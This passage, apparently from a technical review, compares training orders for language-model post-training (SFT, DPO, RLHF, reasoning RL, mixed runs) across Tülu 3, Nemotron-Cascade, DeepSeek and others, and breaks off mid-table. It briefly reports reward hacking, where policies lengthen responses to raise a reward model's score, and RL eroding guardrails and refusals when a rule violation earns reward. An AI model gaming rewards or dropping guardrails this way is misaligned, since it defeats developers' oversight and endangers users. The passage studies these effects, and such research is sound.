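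Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR on GSM8K from two starting points, an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems. With the same KL penalty coefficient β, the run from the SFT checkpoint had a larger KL divergence from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores.

This supports having a preference stage more than it supports putting that stage first. The DPO run had received an extra stage of training, some of it on maths. Its smaller KL also excludes how far DPO had already moved the model. A test of the order would compare DPO followed by RLVR with RLVR followed by DPO, using the same data.

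Tülu 3 also tested adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward. This made results noisier and lowered GSM8K performance compared with correctness alone. The result favours separate stages over combining the rewards, at least with the reward model used in 2024.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept the same three stages for a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought. They report gains at every stage, and conclude that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for effective RL. They built preference pairs with a strong contrast between the better and worse response. As in Tülu 3, preference training here improves reasoning as well as the style of the model's responses.

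Olmo 3's last stage is broader than Tülu 3's. It includes code and general chat, and it still uses preference-like rewards because some of its prompts have no checkable answer. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a separate Instruct model, which answers without a chain of thought. They used DPO data that favoured concise responses, and they report that the model stayed concise through the RL that followed.

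The finished 32B model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores 80.6 on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-32B scores 80.8 in the same evaluation. Olmo scores higher on IFEval (93.8 to 86.5) and lower on AlpacaEval (69.1 to 75.6). The two models are the same size and were trained in opposite orders, but they also differ in pretraining, data and algorithm, so comparing them is a poor test of order. Their AIME scores do show that either order can produce a strong reasoning model.

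### NVIDIA's five RL stages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took separation much further. The team started from Qwen3's 8B and 14B base models and ran SFT, largely on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. They then ran five RL stages in the following order.

| Stage | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| RLHF | A high score from a 72B reward model |
| Instruction following | Meeting the stated constraints, checked by rules |
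| Maths | A correct final answer |
| Code | A program that passes every test |
| Software engineering | A bug fix that a language model judges similar to the human one |

Some reasons for separating the stages are practical. Rules can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running the programs from one batch of coding problems took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after the team ran the checks asynchronously. In a mixed batch, the quick tasks would wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let each subject have its own response length and settings. Every stage used GRPO on freshly sampled responses, without a KL penalty.

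The RLHF stage lasted about 800 steps of 128 prompts each, or 102,400 prompts counting repeats, eight times as many as DeepSeek's 400 preference steps would have covered. DeepSeek had stopped early because of reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a 7B reward model. The policy raised its score by writing longer responses, and training stayed stable for only 350 steps until they added several stabilising techniques. With a 72B reward model, response length stayed much steadier and the techniques were unnecessary. AIME 2025 accuracy was also about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one.

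DeepSeek's limit therefore seems to come more from its reward model than from preference RL in general. The prompts may have mattered too. Wang and colleagues removed maths and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF data because the reward model scored responses to both unreliably. In an early run that kept the maths prompts, AIME 2025 accuracy fell by 2%.

### Why maths and code no longer come first

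In an early version of the pipeline, Wang and colleagues ran maths RL and code RL first, then RLHF and instruction following. They reversed the order after finding that RLHF gave maths RL a much better starting point. After RLHF, the model reasoned more accurately, repeated itself less and used fewer tokens, and maths RL needed far fewer steps.

The design of the RLHF stage helps explain why reasoning got shorter. The reward model normally receives only the final answer, without the chain of thought. But if the model being trained is still reasoning at the 12,000-token limit, the reward model receives the unfinished text and usually gives it a low score. Training therefore discourages rambling, even though nothing in the stage checks the reasoning.

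Shorter reasoning matters because a problem counts as wrong if the model runs out of tokens. Small and medium-sized SFT models left 15% to 20% of their AIME attempts unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. On coding problems, RLHF sharply reduced reasoning tokens while accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, even though the RLHF stage included no coding prompts.

It is less clear that the preferences themselves produced the benefit. A penalty for overlong responses might bring much of the same benefit, and a developer could add one to maths RL without a reward model. The maths stage already includes a compression phase with a limit of 24,000 tokens, before the limit rises to 32,000 and then 40,000. Wang and colleagues report no run that separates the effect of brevity from that of preference.

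The advantages they list also concern the starting point and speed of maths RL. They say that starting from an RLHF model improves performance, but give no final scores for the order they abandoned, so the size of the gain is unknown. The position of the instruction-following stage seems to matter less for maths, since starting maths RL straight after RLHF, without that stage in between, gave very similar results.

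### The 8B model after each stage

The main 8B model is unified, so users can switch its chain of thought on or off. The table shows IFEval scores for direct answers and all other scores for thinking mode. IFBench is a newer test of instruction following with less familiar constraints, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instruction following | Maths | Code | Software engineering (final) |
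|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

RLHF raised ArenaHard by 20.1 points, and the final model scored only 2.2 points below that peak. RLHF also helped competitive programming more than any other stage, adding 11.0 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 4.7 from code RL. Most of the gain in maths, by contrast, came from maths RL, which raised AIME 2025 by 6.7 points. That score fell by 1.8 points over the next two stages, or about half a problem out of 30.

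Nearly all of the ArenaHard loss came from instruction-following RL. The same was true of two other models, an 8B and a 14B that always think before answering.

| Change in ArenaHard | During RLHF | During instruction following | During maths, code and software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B unified | +20.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| 8B thinking-only | +18.2 | −3.6 | −0.5 |
| 14B thinking-only | +16.2 | −2.9 | −0.7 |

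Three consecutive stages of RL on technical tasks lowered the preference score by less than a point in every model. This is the strongest evidence for the preference-first order, because it contradicts the main worry that long reasoning RL would gradually undo what a model had learned from preference training.

However, ArenaHard is a somewhat lenient test of that worry because its prompts include many technical problems, so better coding could offset a decline in tone or helpfulness in the overall score. A separate score for ordinary conversation after each stage would show whether that happened, but the stage tables don't include one.

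The unified model also scored close to the thinking-only 8B model, with 80.1 against 81.4 on AIME 2025 and 74.3 against 74.5 on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba had split Qwen3 into separate models because combining the two modes seemed to reduce quality. Wang and colleagues credit their result to including responses in both modes for the same SFT prompts and dividing every RLHF batch equally between the modes.

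### Four reasons for expecting little forgetting

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why sequential RL stages should cause less forgetting than sequential SFT stages. The scores support some of these reasons better than others.

One explanation is that the model generates its own training data, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the samples as long as it remains useful. This agrees with the studies in which on-policy training caused less forgetting than SFT. But on-policy sampling evidently doesn't prevent large losses by itself. Every stage here was strictly on-policy, yet during the RLHF stage the unified model's IFEval score fell from 70.8 to 50.1, and the two thinking-only models lost 20.8 and 13.6 points.

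They also argue that RL optimises the expected reward instead of copying exact tokens, so knowledge persists if it still helps to earn reward. That condition can fail when the reward ignores writing quality. For example, a rule that checks only whether a summary has fewer than 300 words gives full marks to a badly written one. In early experiments, instruction-following RL with such a reward noticeably lowered ArenaHard scores, because good writing no longer increased the reward.

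For the thinking-only models, they fixed this by bringing the preference reward back. A response that breaks a constraint earns 0, and one that meets the constraints earns

r = 1 + σ(z)

where z is the reward model's score, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. A compliant response one standard deviation above the mean earns 1.73, and one that is equally far below earns 1.27. Quality then counts, but never enough to excuse a broken constraint. For the unified model, they instead trained instruction following only on direct answers, which did less harm to its preference score. Part of the low forgetting thus comes from specific protections and can't be credited to RL in general.

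Their next explanation is that the rewards overlap. Preference, maths, code and instruction-following rewards all favour accurate and useful responses, they argue, so training on one seldom works against another. They expect trouble only where rewards conflict sharply and the prompts are similar. The maths and code stages fit this explanation well. The IFEval collapse fits the exception they describe, although instruction following is on their own list of overlapping rewards. They attribute the collapse to RLHF prompts that resemble IFEval's and to a reward model that gives higher scores to qualities at odds with strict constraints.

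That account is plausible but incomplete. Scores on IFBench, which also tests strict constraints, rose by 0.7 to 3.3 points during the same RLHF stage. If the reward model had taught a general disregard for constraints, those scores should have fallen. The models scored only 21 to 24 on IFBench before that stage, so they may have had little ability to lose. Or the damage may have been specific to the kinds of constraint and prompt in IFEval.

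Finally, they kept the stages' prompts as distinct as possible and ordered the stages from general to specialised, so that generic behaviour would not overwrite specialised skills. The 2% drop on AIME when maths prompts remained in RLHF supports keeping the prompts apart. The tables contain no test of the general-to-specialised rule, because no general stage follows a specialised one. They show only that RLHF didn't harm maths and coding skills learned through SFT, and skills learned through RL might be more or less fragile than those.

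The next stage more than reversed the IFEval collapse, raising the score by 40.3 points, to well above its level after SFT. This may be the most useful result in the tables for a developer choosing an order, because it shows that a large loss is dangerous only if no later stage trains the same skill directly.

### Instruction following first in Nemotron-Cascade 2

In March 2026, NVIDIA reversed the order of the first two stages. Its new model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Training began with instruction-following RL, followed by a short stage combining science questions, tool use and structured output. Next came on-policy distillation to restore lost skills, then RLHF, and then long-context, code and software-engineering RL.

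This is surprising because Wang and colleagues had already tried instruction following before RLHF and reported "much worse results". They gave no figures for that order, but their tables suggest it did worse because RLHF lowers IFEval scores by 20 points, which could undo the gains from an earlier stage that trains for IFEval.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that this problem had largely gone away. Instruction-following RL could still lower preference scores, but the new RLHF stage had a negligible effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to train strict compliance as far as possible first, then use RLHF to restore preference scores. Running instruction-following RL early also produced a strong teacher for the distillation round.

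NVIDIA had changed the RLHF stage itself in several ways.

| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Before instruction following | After instruction following |
| Reward model | 72B, outputs a score | 235B, reasons about two responses and then scores them |
| Length | About 800 steps | About 30 steps |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.03 |
| Modes trained (unified 8B in the first version) | Thinking and direct answers | Thinking only |

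With 128 prompts per step, the new stage covered about 3,840 prompts, less than 4% as many as before. NVIDIA added a KL penalty specifically to preserve abilities in other domains, with a coefficient 30 times the one DeepSeek used for R1. The reward model compared all 120 pairs of the 16 responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a large reward model of this kind would handle strict instructions better.

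*Nemotron-Cascade 2* attributes the new order to changes in the model's behaviour caused by better SFT data and more complex RL tasks. The gentler RLHF stage seems at least as good an explanation, because a stage that is so short and kept so close to its starting point can probably go almost anywhere in a pipeline without erasing much. NVIDIA changed the reward model, length, penalty and order together, so it isn't possible to tell which change protected instruction following.

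One of the changes has some evidence of its own. Training RLHF on direct answers as well as thinking slightly improved results on some benchmarks, but it damaged instruction following so badly that the model couldn't fully regain its earlier level. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, however, splitting RLHF equally between the two modes had been one of the main reasons for its success.

The new order preserved instruction following. IFBench accuracy reached 83.1% with instruction-following RL, and the finished model scored 82.9%. The 0.2-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the distillation round before RLHF used a teacher trained on instruction following.

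The new pipeline also has no maths RL stage. NVIDIA considered the SFT checkpoint good enough to act as the maths teacher during distillation. Code and software-engineering RL still come after RLHF, as in the first version, but RL on science questions with checkable answers now comes before it.

NVIDIA concludes that no order is right for every model, and its reversal within four months is good evidence for that. It chose the new order by observing which domains interfered with each other. Science, tool-use and structured-output tasks could share a stage because scores held steady or improved when NVIDIA mixed them. Long-context training had its own stage because adding other domains lowered scores on unrelated tests. This approach is sensible, but it gives other developers little guidance until they run the same experiments.

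### Safety by stage, and the case for early guardrails

Neither the stage tables for Nemotron-Cascade nor the main results for Nemotron-Cascade 2 include a safety benchmark, although both pipelines included safety training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 used 4,000 safety examples in SFT, alongside millions of chat examples, and included synthetic safety data in RLHF. Its last stage trained an agent to edit and run software over as many as 200 turns. Rewarding the agent for finishing the task might have weakened refusals, as rewarding correct answers did in the search agents that Yang and colleagues studied, but NVIDIA's published scores don't measure this.

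Tülu 3 is the exception. Lambert and colleagues published an average over six safety tests for every stage, with higher scores being safer.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Most of the safety loss came from preference training. DPO lowered the average by 2.2 to 5.9 points, while RLVR changed it by −1.7, −0.7 and +1.2 points. The loss under DPO occurred even though about 15% of the prompts available for that stage concerned safety or requests the model should decline. During the same stage, the 8B model's AlpacaEval preference score nearly tripled while its safety average fell.

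The small changes during RLVR agree with Cho and colleagues' finding that reasoning RL usually does little harm to refusals. But Tülu 3's RLVR stage was brief, had a KL penalty and produced shorter responses than reasoning models typically do, so it is weak evidence about what thousands of steps would do. The averages also don't show which of the six tests declined.

These results fit poorly with a common argument for doing preference training first. In the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes an agent that operates websites, trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL on completed tasks. Verma argues that developers must establish safety and taste before RL optimizes hard for task reward, because otherwise RL will sacrifice a guardrail to raise the completion rate by a few points.

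The DPO data in this design comes from a checker that passes or fails each action. Each training pair is built from two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions, with the action that passed labeled as preferred. For example, if the user wanted a task marked as high priority, the preferred action sets the priority to "High" and the rejected action sets it to "Low". Comparing single steps avoids penalizing the good actions in an attempt that failed because of one bad action.

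The argument's weakness is that RL can erode a guardrail learned earlier, like any other behaviour the reward doesn't measure. If violating a rule raises the completion rate, RL still reinforces the violation after DPO. Training the guardrail after RL avoids this pressure.

Preference training before RL can make violations rarer, which matters because RL reinforces only what the model samples. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 20% of its attempts, and RL samples a group of 16 attempts per task. The chance that a group contains at least one violation is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. If DPO first reduces the violation rate to 1%, the chance falls to 15%, but that is still about 150 groups over 1,000 tasks. If the violation is the only attempt in its group to succeed, GRPO gives it the largest advantage possible for a group of that size. Early preference training therefore delays the problem without removing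 it, because a long RL run gives the model many chances to sample a violation that earns reward.

Verma gives reasons for the order but no experiment that reverses it. The book's other reason is easier to defend. It says developers should do as much as they can in stable stages that need little compute, and save RL, which is less stable and needs more compute, for what can only be learned that way. This advice fits the compute Tülu 3 reports for DPO and PPO. It applies less well to Nemotron-Cascade, where preference training was itself 800 steps of RL.

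To preserve a guardrail through later RL, a developer could include it in the reward, as Wang and colleagues did with the preference score while training instruction following. An agent would then get no reward for completing a task through a forbidden action, and RL would not reinforce the violation. This works only for violations the checker can detect, so Verma also keeps the agent in a sandbox throughout training and requires human confirmation for risky actions on the live system.

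## One run with all rewards, from DeepSeek-V3.2 onward

DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage. MiniMax and SK Telecom have since described RL runs that also mix domains. In a mixed run, the developer has to weight the rewards instead of ordering them. Each reward's influence depends partly on how the RL algorithm scales rewards. DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage in its next generation of models.

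### Specialists, then one mixed stage

DeepSeek began V3.2's post-training by fine-tuning copies of one base checkpoint into specialists for maths, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general questions. It trained each specialist with large-scale RL, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

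This further RL, the mixed stage, runs GRPO for thousands of steps on prompts from every domain, and the type of prompt determines the reward.

| Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and agent tasks | Rule-based check of the outcome, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward |
| General tasks | Score from a language model that judges the response against a rubric for that prompt |

DeepSeek-R1's last stage had also mixed maths and code with general prompts, but DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because of reward hacking. V3.2's mixed stage ran much longer. The rubrics may have made this possible, since a list of criteria for each prompt is probably harder to exploit than a single reward model's overall score, but this explanation is untested.

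DeepSeek says training in a single stage balances performance across domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training, but it reports no staged run for comparison. A fair test would train on one domain after another, starting from the same distilled checkpoint and using the same prompts for the same number of steps.

The closest comparison is V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data. DeepSeek rates V3.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Speciale above both. Training on other domains in the same run may therefore reduce reasoning ability somewhat. But Speciale also had a weaker length penalty and extra training on mathematical proofs, and either could explain the difference.

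The specialists also make the claim about forgetting harder to interpret. Before the mixed stage began, the model had already learned every domain from text the specialists generated, and performed nearly as well as they did. V3.2 is therefore better evidence that a mixed run can maintain and refine many skills at once than that it can teach them from scratch.

Moonshot AI combined these rewards before DeepSeek did, for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its post on the Kimi website distinguishes verifiable tasks, such as maths and competition coding, from non-verifiable ones, such as writing a research report. Moonshot used RL on both, and the model judged its own responses to non-verifiable tasks against rubrics.

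### Why mixing protects a skill

*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) writes the objective of a mixed run as

J = Σ α_d · E[R_d]

where α_d is the share of prompts from domain d and R_d is that domain's reward. Let g_d be the gradient of the expected reward in domain d. One small update with learning rate η then changes the expected reward in domain k by approximately

η · (α_k ‖g_k‖² + Σ α_d g_k · g_d)

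where the sum covers all the other domains. The first term is the effect of the domain's own prompts, and it is never negative. The sum is the effect of everyone else's prompts, which can help or hurt.

Suppose the maths and chat gradients both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, so the two domains conflict. A step on chat alone lowers the maths reward by 0.5η. A step on an equal mixture raises both rewards by 0.5η − 0.25η = 0.25η, although each improves more slowly than it would if trained alone.

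This protection has limits. Maths improves in the example only while it makes up more than a third of the batch, so a small amount of old data may not be enough. The maths gradient also shrinks as the model approaches its best maths performance, and chat training can then lower the maths score until the gradient grows again. A mixed run therefore tends to settle at a compromise that depends on the proportions. An ability with no prompts in the batch has an α of zero and gets no direct protection, as in a sequential pipeline.

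### Reward scales in a mixed batch

A domain's influence depends on both its share of the prompts and how GRPO rescales the rewards. The standard version, which *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses for several reasoning domains, divides by the group's standard deviation. The formula in V3.2's report subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table applies both formulas to two invented prompts with four responses each.

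| Prompt | Rewards | Standard GRPO | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, checked answer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| Chat, reward-model score | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, +0.1, −0.1, 0 |

The four chat responses are almost equally good, and their rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.07. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.1 into an advantage of 1.41, larger than the advantage for solving the maths problem. If the reward model's scores vary by 0.1 for reasons unrelated to quality, training reinforces that noise as strongly as correct maths.

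This is a general property of the standard formula. In any group of G responses whose rewards are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to G:

Σ A_i² = Σ (r_i − mean)² / std² = G

The two groups in the table each add up to 4, so by this measure every prompt whose rewards vary has the same total weight, however trivial the variation.

The proportions of a mixed batch can shift during training because a prompt provides no signal when all the model's attempts at it get the same reward. This often happens with checked maths answers, which may be all right or all wrong, but a reward model rarely gives four answers identical scores. In a batch of 100 maths prompts and 100 chat prompts, for example, the model might solve 40 of the maths problems on every attempt. If all the other prompts still provide a signal, maths makes up 60 of the remaining 160, or 37.5% instead of half. Its share keeps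 falling as the model masters more problems, unless the developer replaces them.

V3.2's formula avoids inflating the chat advantages, the largest of which is a fifth of the maths one in the table. But the result now depends on the reward model's units. Multiplying all the chat scores by 10 would raise that advantage to 1, twice the maths one, while standard GRPO would give the same advantages as before. With either formula, developers still have to decide how much a better chat response is worth compared with a correct answer. *When Domains Interact* attributes the difficulty to GRPO's implicit assumption that all rewards come from one kind of task.

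Coarser scores are one way to limit the problem. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) rewards maths with 1 or 0 and code with the fraction of tests passed. On some of its creative-writing prompts, a judge gives 1 if the response is better than a reference, 0.5 if comparable and 0 if worse. Four nearly equal responses would probably all score the same and provide no signal. But the model also learns nothing from small but real improvements.

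### Adding rewards on one response

In a mixed batch, each prompt has its own kind of reward, so a style score on a chat prompt cannot compensate for a wrong answer to a maths prompt. But if a developer adds a style reward and a correctness reward for the same response, a high style score can compensate for a wrong answer. The invented example below has four responses to one maths problem, each with a style score out of 10.

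| Response | Correct | Style | Advantage if rewards are added first | Advantage if each is scaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.15 | −0.18 |
| B | 0 | 9 | +1.61 | +0.57 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −0.23 | −1.00 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −0.23 | +0.61 |

Simply adding the rewards makes training reinforce only B, which is wrong but well written, and discourage both correct responses. Scaling each reward within the group before adding them gives D, a correct response, the highest total by a small margin. SK Telecom used GDPO, a method of this kind, for its model A.X K2. Scaling does not fully solve the problem, because B still has a positive advantage and A, which is correct, has a negative one.

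A gate is stricter, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for long agent tasks. A judge first checks whether the response is a valid, executable series of tool calls. Responses that fail get the minimum reward, and only those that pass are judged for quality. Similarly, in NVIDIA's instruction-following reward for Nemotron-Cascade and OpenAI's safe-completion reward, high quality can't make up for a broken constraint or unsafe content.

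MiniMax, a Chinese developer, adds three rewards on its agent tasks:

r = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf

In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), r_perf measures task success and r_speed rewards finishing quickly relative to a reference time. The process reward penalises faults such as mixing languages or calling a tool in the wrong format. The choice of β determines whether a fast failure could earn more than a slow success. In Tülu 3, adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward lowered maths performance, so these coefficients need to be chosen carefully even when the batch is well balanced.

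### MiniMax-M2's changing proportions

MiniMax trained its M2 models in several RL stages, each with a mix of reasoning, coding, agent and general prompts. Later stages had more agent and coding prompts and fewer reasoning and general ones. MiniMax also made the problems harder from stage to stage and raised the context length limit separately for each domain.

This pipeline still has an order, but a less strict one, because every domain stays in the batch throughout. The developer can concentrate on agent tasks late in training while the remaining reasoning prompts still counteract forgetting. The share of reasoning prompts needed depends on how strongly the domains conflict. Maths needed a third of the batch in the earlier example, but would need only 9% with a dot product of −0.1.

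MiniMax argues that RL on agent tasks alone risks erasing general knowledge and reasoning, and that when domains are trained in sequence, gains in one erode earlier gains in others. It gives no scores as evidence. The Nemotron-Cascade results only partly support the second claim, since preference training sharply lowered IFEval scores but the later technical stages barely affected preference scores. How much earlier gains erode seems to depend on the domains involved.

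*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized model, also warns that RL on maths alone may weaken coding or instruction following. The model trains on easier prompts before harder ones, with difficulty measured by how often it solved each prompt in ten attempts before RL. This schedule could unintentionally put domains with many easy prompts first, so JoyAI's developers balance the domains as well as the difficulty. They made the ten attempts with a checkpoint that had already been through DPO, so preference training came before the mixed run.

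### A.X K2 and late safety data

The South Korean company SK Telecom released A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. It went through several stages of RL. Every stage trained instruction following, human preference and tool use together, and later stages added safety.

SK Telecom chose joint training after finding that RL on a single capability often led to over-optimisation. The model learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviours the stage did not cover. This is direct experience with a large model, so it is more useful than a general warning about forgetting, but the company gives no figures and does not say which capabilities suffered.

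A.X K2 is also not a test of mixing reasoning RL with preference RL, because its RL data has no group of maths or coding problems with checked answers. SK Telecom considered other capabilities better suited to on-policy RL, so it taught maths and code mainly through SFT, with about 676,000 maths and 562,000 coding examples in the main SFT stage. The finished model scored 97.1 on AIME 2026, the highest of the eight models in SK Telecom's comparison, and a developer that can reach this level through SFT has less reason to worry about where to put reasoning RL.

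Between stages, SK Telecom tested the latest checkpoint, looked for its weakest behaviours and created new data to address them. It then changed the mixture for the next stage. This is a sensible way to deal with forgetting without having to predict it, but it catches only what the tests measure.

Safety training began before RL, with about 79,000 safety examples in the main SFT stage, a little under 1% of all SFT data. The later RL stages added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. A language model judged each response on nine dimensions, including informativeness and several kinds of harm, so the model being trained could not score well merely by refusing. SK Telecom also used examples of preferred and rejected responses to safety questions.

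The early RL stages had neither safety prompts nor a KL penalty, so nothing in them directly protected the refusals learned in SFT. The later safety data could have repaired any damage. SK Telecom's benchmark evaluation covers six categories, but safety is not one of them, so the results do not show whether there was any damage or whether adding safety data from the start would have worked better.

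Descriptions of the other mixed pipelines give less detail about safety. MiniMax's four domains do not include it, although general prompts could. DeepSeek's description of V3.2's mixed stage mentions human alignment but does not name a safety reward. A run that combines reasoning and preference rewards therefore does not necessarily include safety training, even if it is described as using all rewards.

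### Slow tasks and shared settings

Mixing tasks in one run also causes practical problems. NVIDIA kept maths and code in separate RL stages partly because their answers take different amounts of time to check. Agent tasks make this mismatch worse. MiniMax reports that a single attempt takes anywhere from seconds to hours and can reach 192,000 tokens.

If the training system uses attempts in the order they started, fast ones wait behind slow ones and hardware sits idle. If it uses whichever attempts finish first, the early batches fill up with short, easy tasks and the hard ones collect in later batches. MiniMax says this makes training unstable. It also partly defeats the purpose of mixing, since the model unintentionally trains on short tasks before long ones.

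MiniMax's compromise is a sliding window over the queue. With 1,000 attempts in the queue and a window of 30%, the system may use any finished attempt among the first 300 but none beyond them. The window moves forward only as the system uses the attempts at the front, so a slow task can fall only a limited amount behind. A narrower window keeps the mixture closer to the intended one but wastes more computing time.

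The domains in a mixed run also have to share some settings, such as the learning rate and batch size of each update. Others, such as the strength of the KL penalty, can vary from prompt to prompt. DeepSeek found with V3.2 that the best strength differs between domains, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none. A mixed run can give each domain its own coefficient, though each coefficient is another setting to tune.

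SK Telecom used the same settings throughout, with 80 prompts per batch and 16 responses to each. If four groups of data shared a batch equally, each update would include only 20 prompts from each group, making each group's signal noisier. A.X K2's RL used about 100,000 prompts in total, or roughly 1,250 batches. JoyAI's developers reused the settings from their single-domain runs without retuning them. That saved work, but we don't know how much better the mixed run could have been with retuning.

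### What replaced DeepSeek's mixed stage

DeepSeek used the mixed stage for only one generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) keeps most of V3.2's pipeline but reports that on-policy distillation has "entirely replaced" mixed RL. DeepSeek still trains specialists with SFT and then GRPO, each on its own domain's prompts and rewards. A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists. On a maths problem, for example, it should learn mainly from the maths specialist.

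This removes the need to compare reward scales across domains. Each reward is used to train only its own specialist, not the student, so DeepSeek doesn't have to decide how a 0.1-point difference in a chat score compares with a correct answer. It still has to choose how much weight to give each teacher.

DeepSeek says the new method largely avoids the performance loss that often occurs in mixed RL, which it had recommended six months earlier as a way to avoid forgetting. Both could be true, since a mixed run might forget less than a sequence of stages and still perform worse than the specialists. But the new claim fits poorly with V3.2's report that RL had closed the gap to the specialists. DeepSeek gives no direct comparison for either claim, so the change is better evidence of which method it now prefers than of how much that method helps.

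With V4, DeepSeek also changed how it scores tasks without checkable answers. The model in training now acts as the judge, using rubrics, and RL trains its judging along with its responses. An improvement over V3.2 on such tasks could come from this change, from distillation, or from the new base model.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better training tasks and environments. DeepSeek deliberately left the training algorithms unchanged, so this does not show that the choice of pipeline is unimportant. DeepSeek also kept some mixing within V4.1's RL by training the model jointly across several different programs for running coding agents, then merging checkpoints from separate runs to start the next round.

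Other developers have adopted similar designs. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixed stage with checkable rewards on mostly scientific and technical tasks, then twelve specialists, then distillation. Moonshot AI seems to have moved in the same direction after Kimi K2. Independent research notes on the release of K2's successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), describe nine specialists, divided by domain and reasoning effort, that teach a single model.

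*InfiX-V1* (November 2026) uses only three specialists. Two are for agent tasks, and the third covers chat, writing, instruction following, alignment, maths, science and code. Its developers fine-tuned the third on all of these subjects together before training specialists with RL. If the RL for such a broad specialist covers the same subjects, its developers still have to choose between mixing the rewards and applying them in sequence.

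## Controlled tests of order in 2026

Reasoning-first, preference-first and mixed pipelines have all produced strong models, so no single order is necessary. Developers rarely change only the order, so their reports can't show how much it matters. In 2026, several research groups trained small models on the same data in different orders. Order sometimes made a large difference, but the better order depended on the model and what it was learning.

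### What production reports leave open

Comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of training order, because the models differ in many other ways. NVIDIA's two Nemotron-Cascade pipelines, for example, differ in SFT data, reward model and number of steps as well as order. DeepSeek said that V3.2's mixed run avoided forgetting, but it had no staged run to compare with.

Starting from the same base model removes only some of these differences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon post-trained a public 106-billion-parameter base model. Reasoning and coding RL came straight after SFT and preference RL came last, with instruction-following RL and three stages of agent training in between. The paper compares the result with two models that other developers built on the same base, but those recipes also used different data and rewards. Chang and colleagues claim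 only that their order worked, not that it is the best one.

One of their comparisons comes closer to testing order. Instruction-following RL brought larger gains when it started from a model that had been through reasoning RL than when it started from the SFT model. But the first model had received an extra stage of training, so a test of order would also need a run with instruction-following RL first and reasoning RL second.

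Scores for the same model can also vary between evaluations. The model from instruction-following RL scored 71.1 on GPQA in one of Amazon's evaluations and 73.4 in another. That 2.3-point gap is as large as many of the losses that developers attribute to a training stage.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the 7B Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The finished reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of them, and the finished direct-answer model to 3.9%. This difference can't be attributed to reasoning training alone, because the two models also had different data and training objectives.

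### Maths and chat in both orders

Cai and colleagues, at Baidu and the University of Alberta, published the most direct test of reasoning and preference rewards in February 2026. They started from the Qwen-2.5-7B base model, without SFT, and used 8,523 maths problems and 7,544 chat prompts. Correct maths answers earned a reward, and a reward model scored the chat responses. They trained on one domain and then the other, in both orders, with two passes through each domain's data. A mixed run put equal numbers of maths and chat prompts in each batch and had the same total number of steps, about 480.

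The maths score in the table averages MATH500, GSM8K and AIME 2024. The chat score averages WildBench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and a creative-writing test. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, so the chat score can be negative.

| Training, with epochs | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only (2) | 61.3 | 3.3 |
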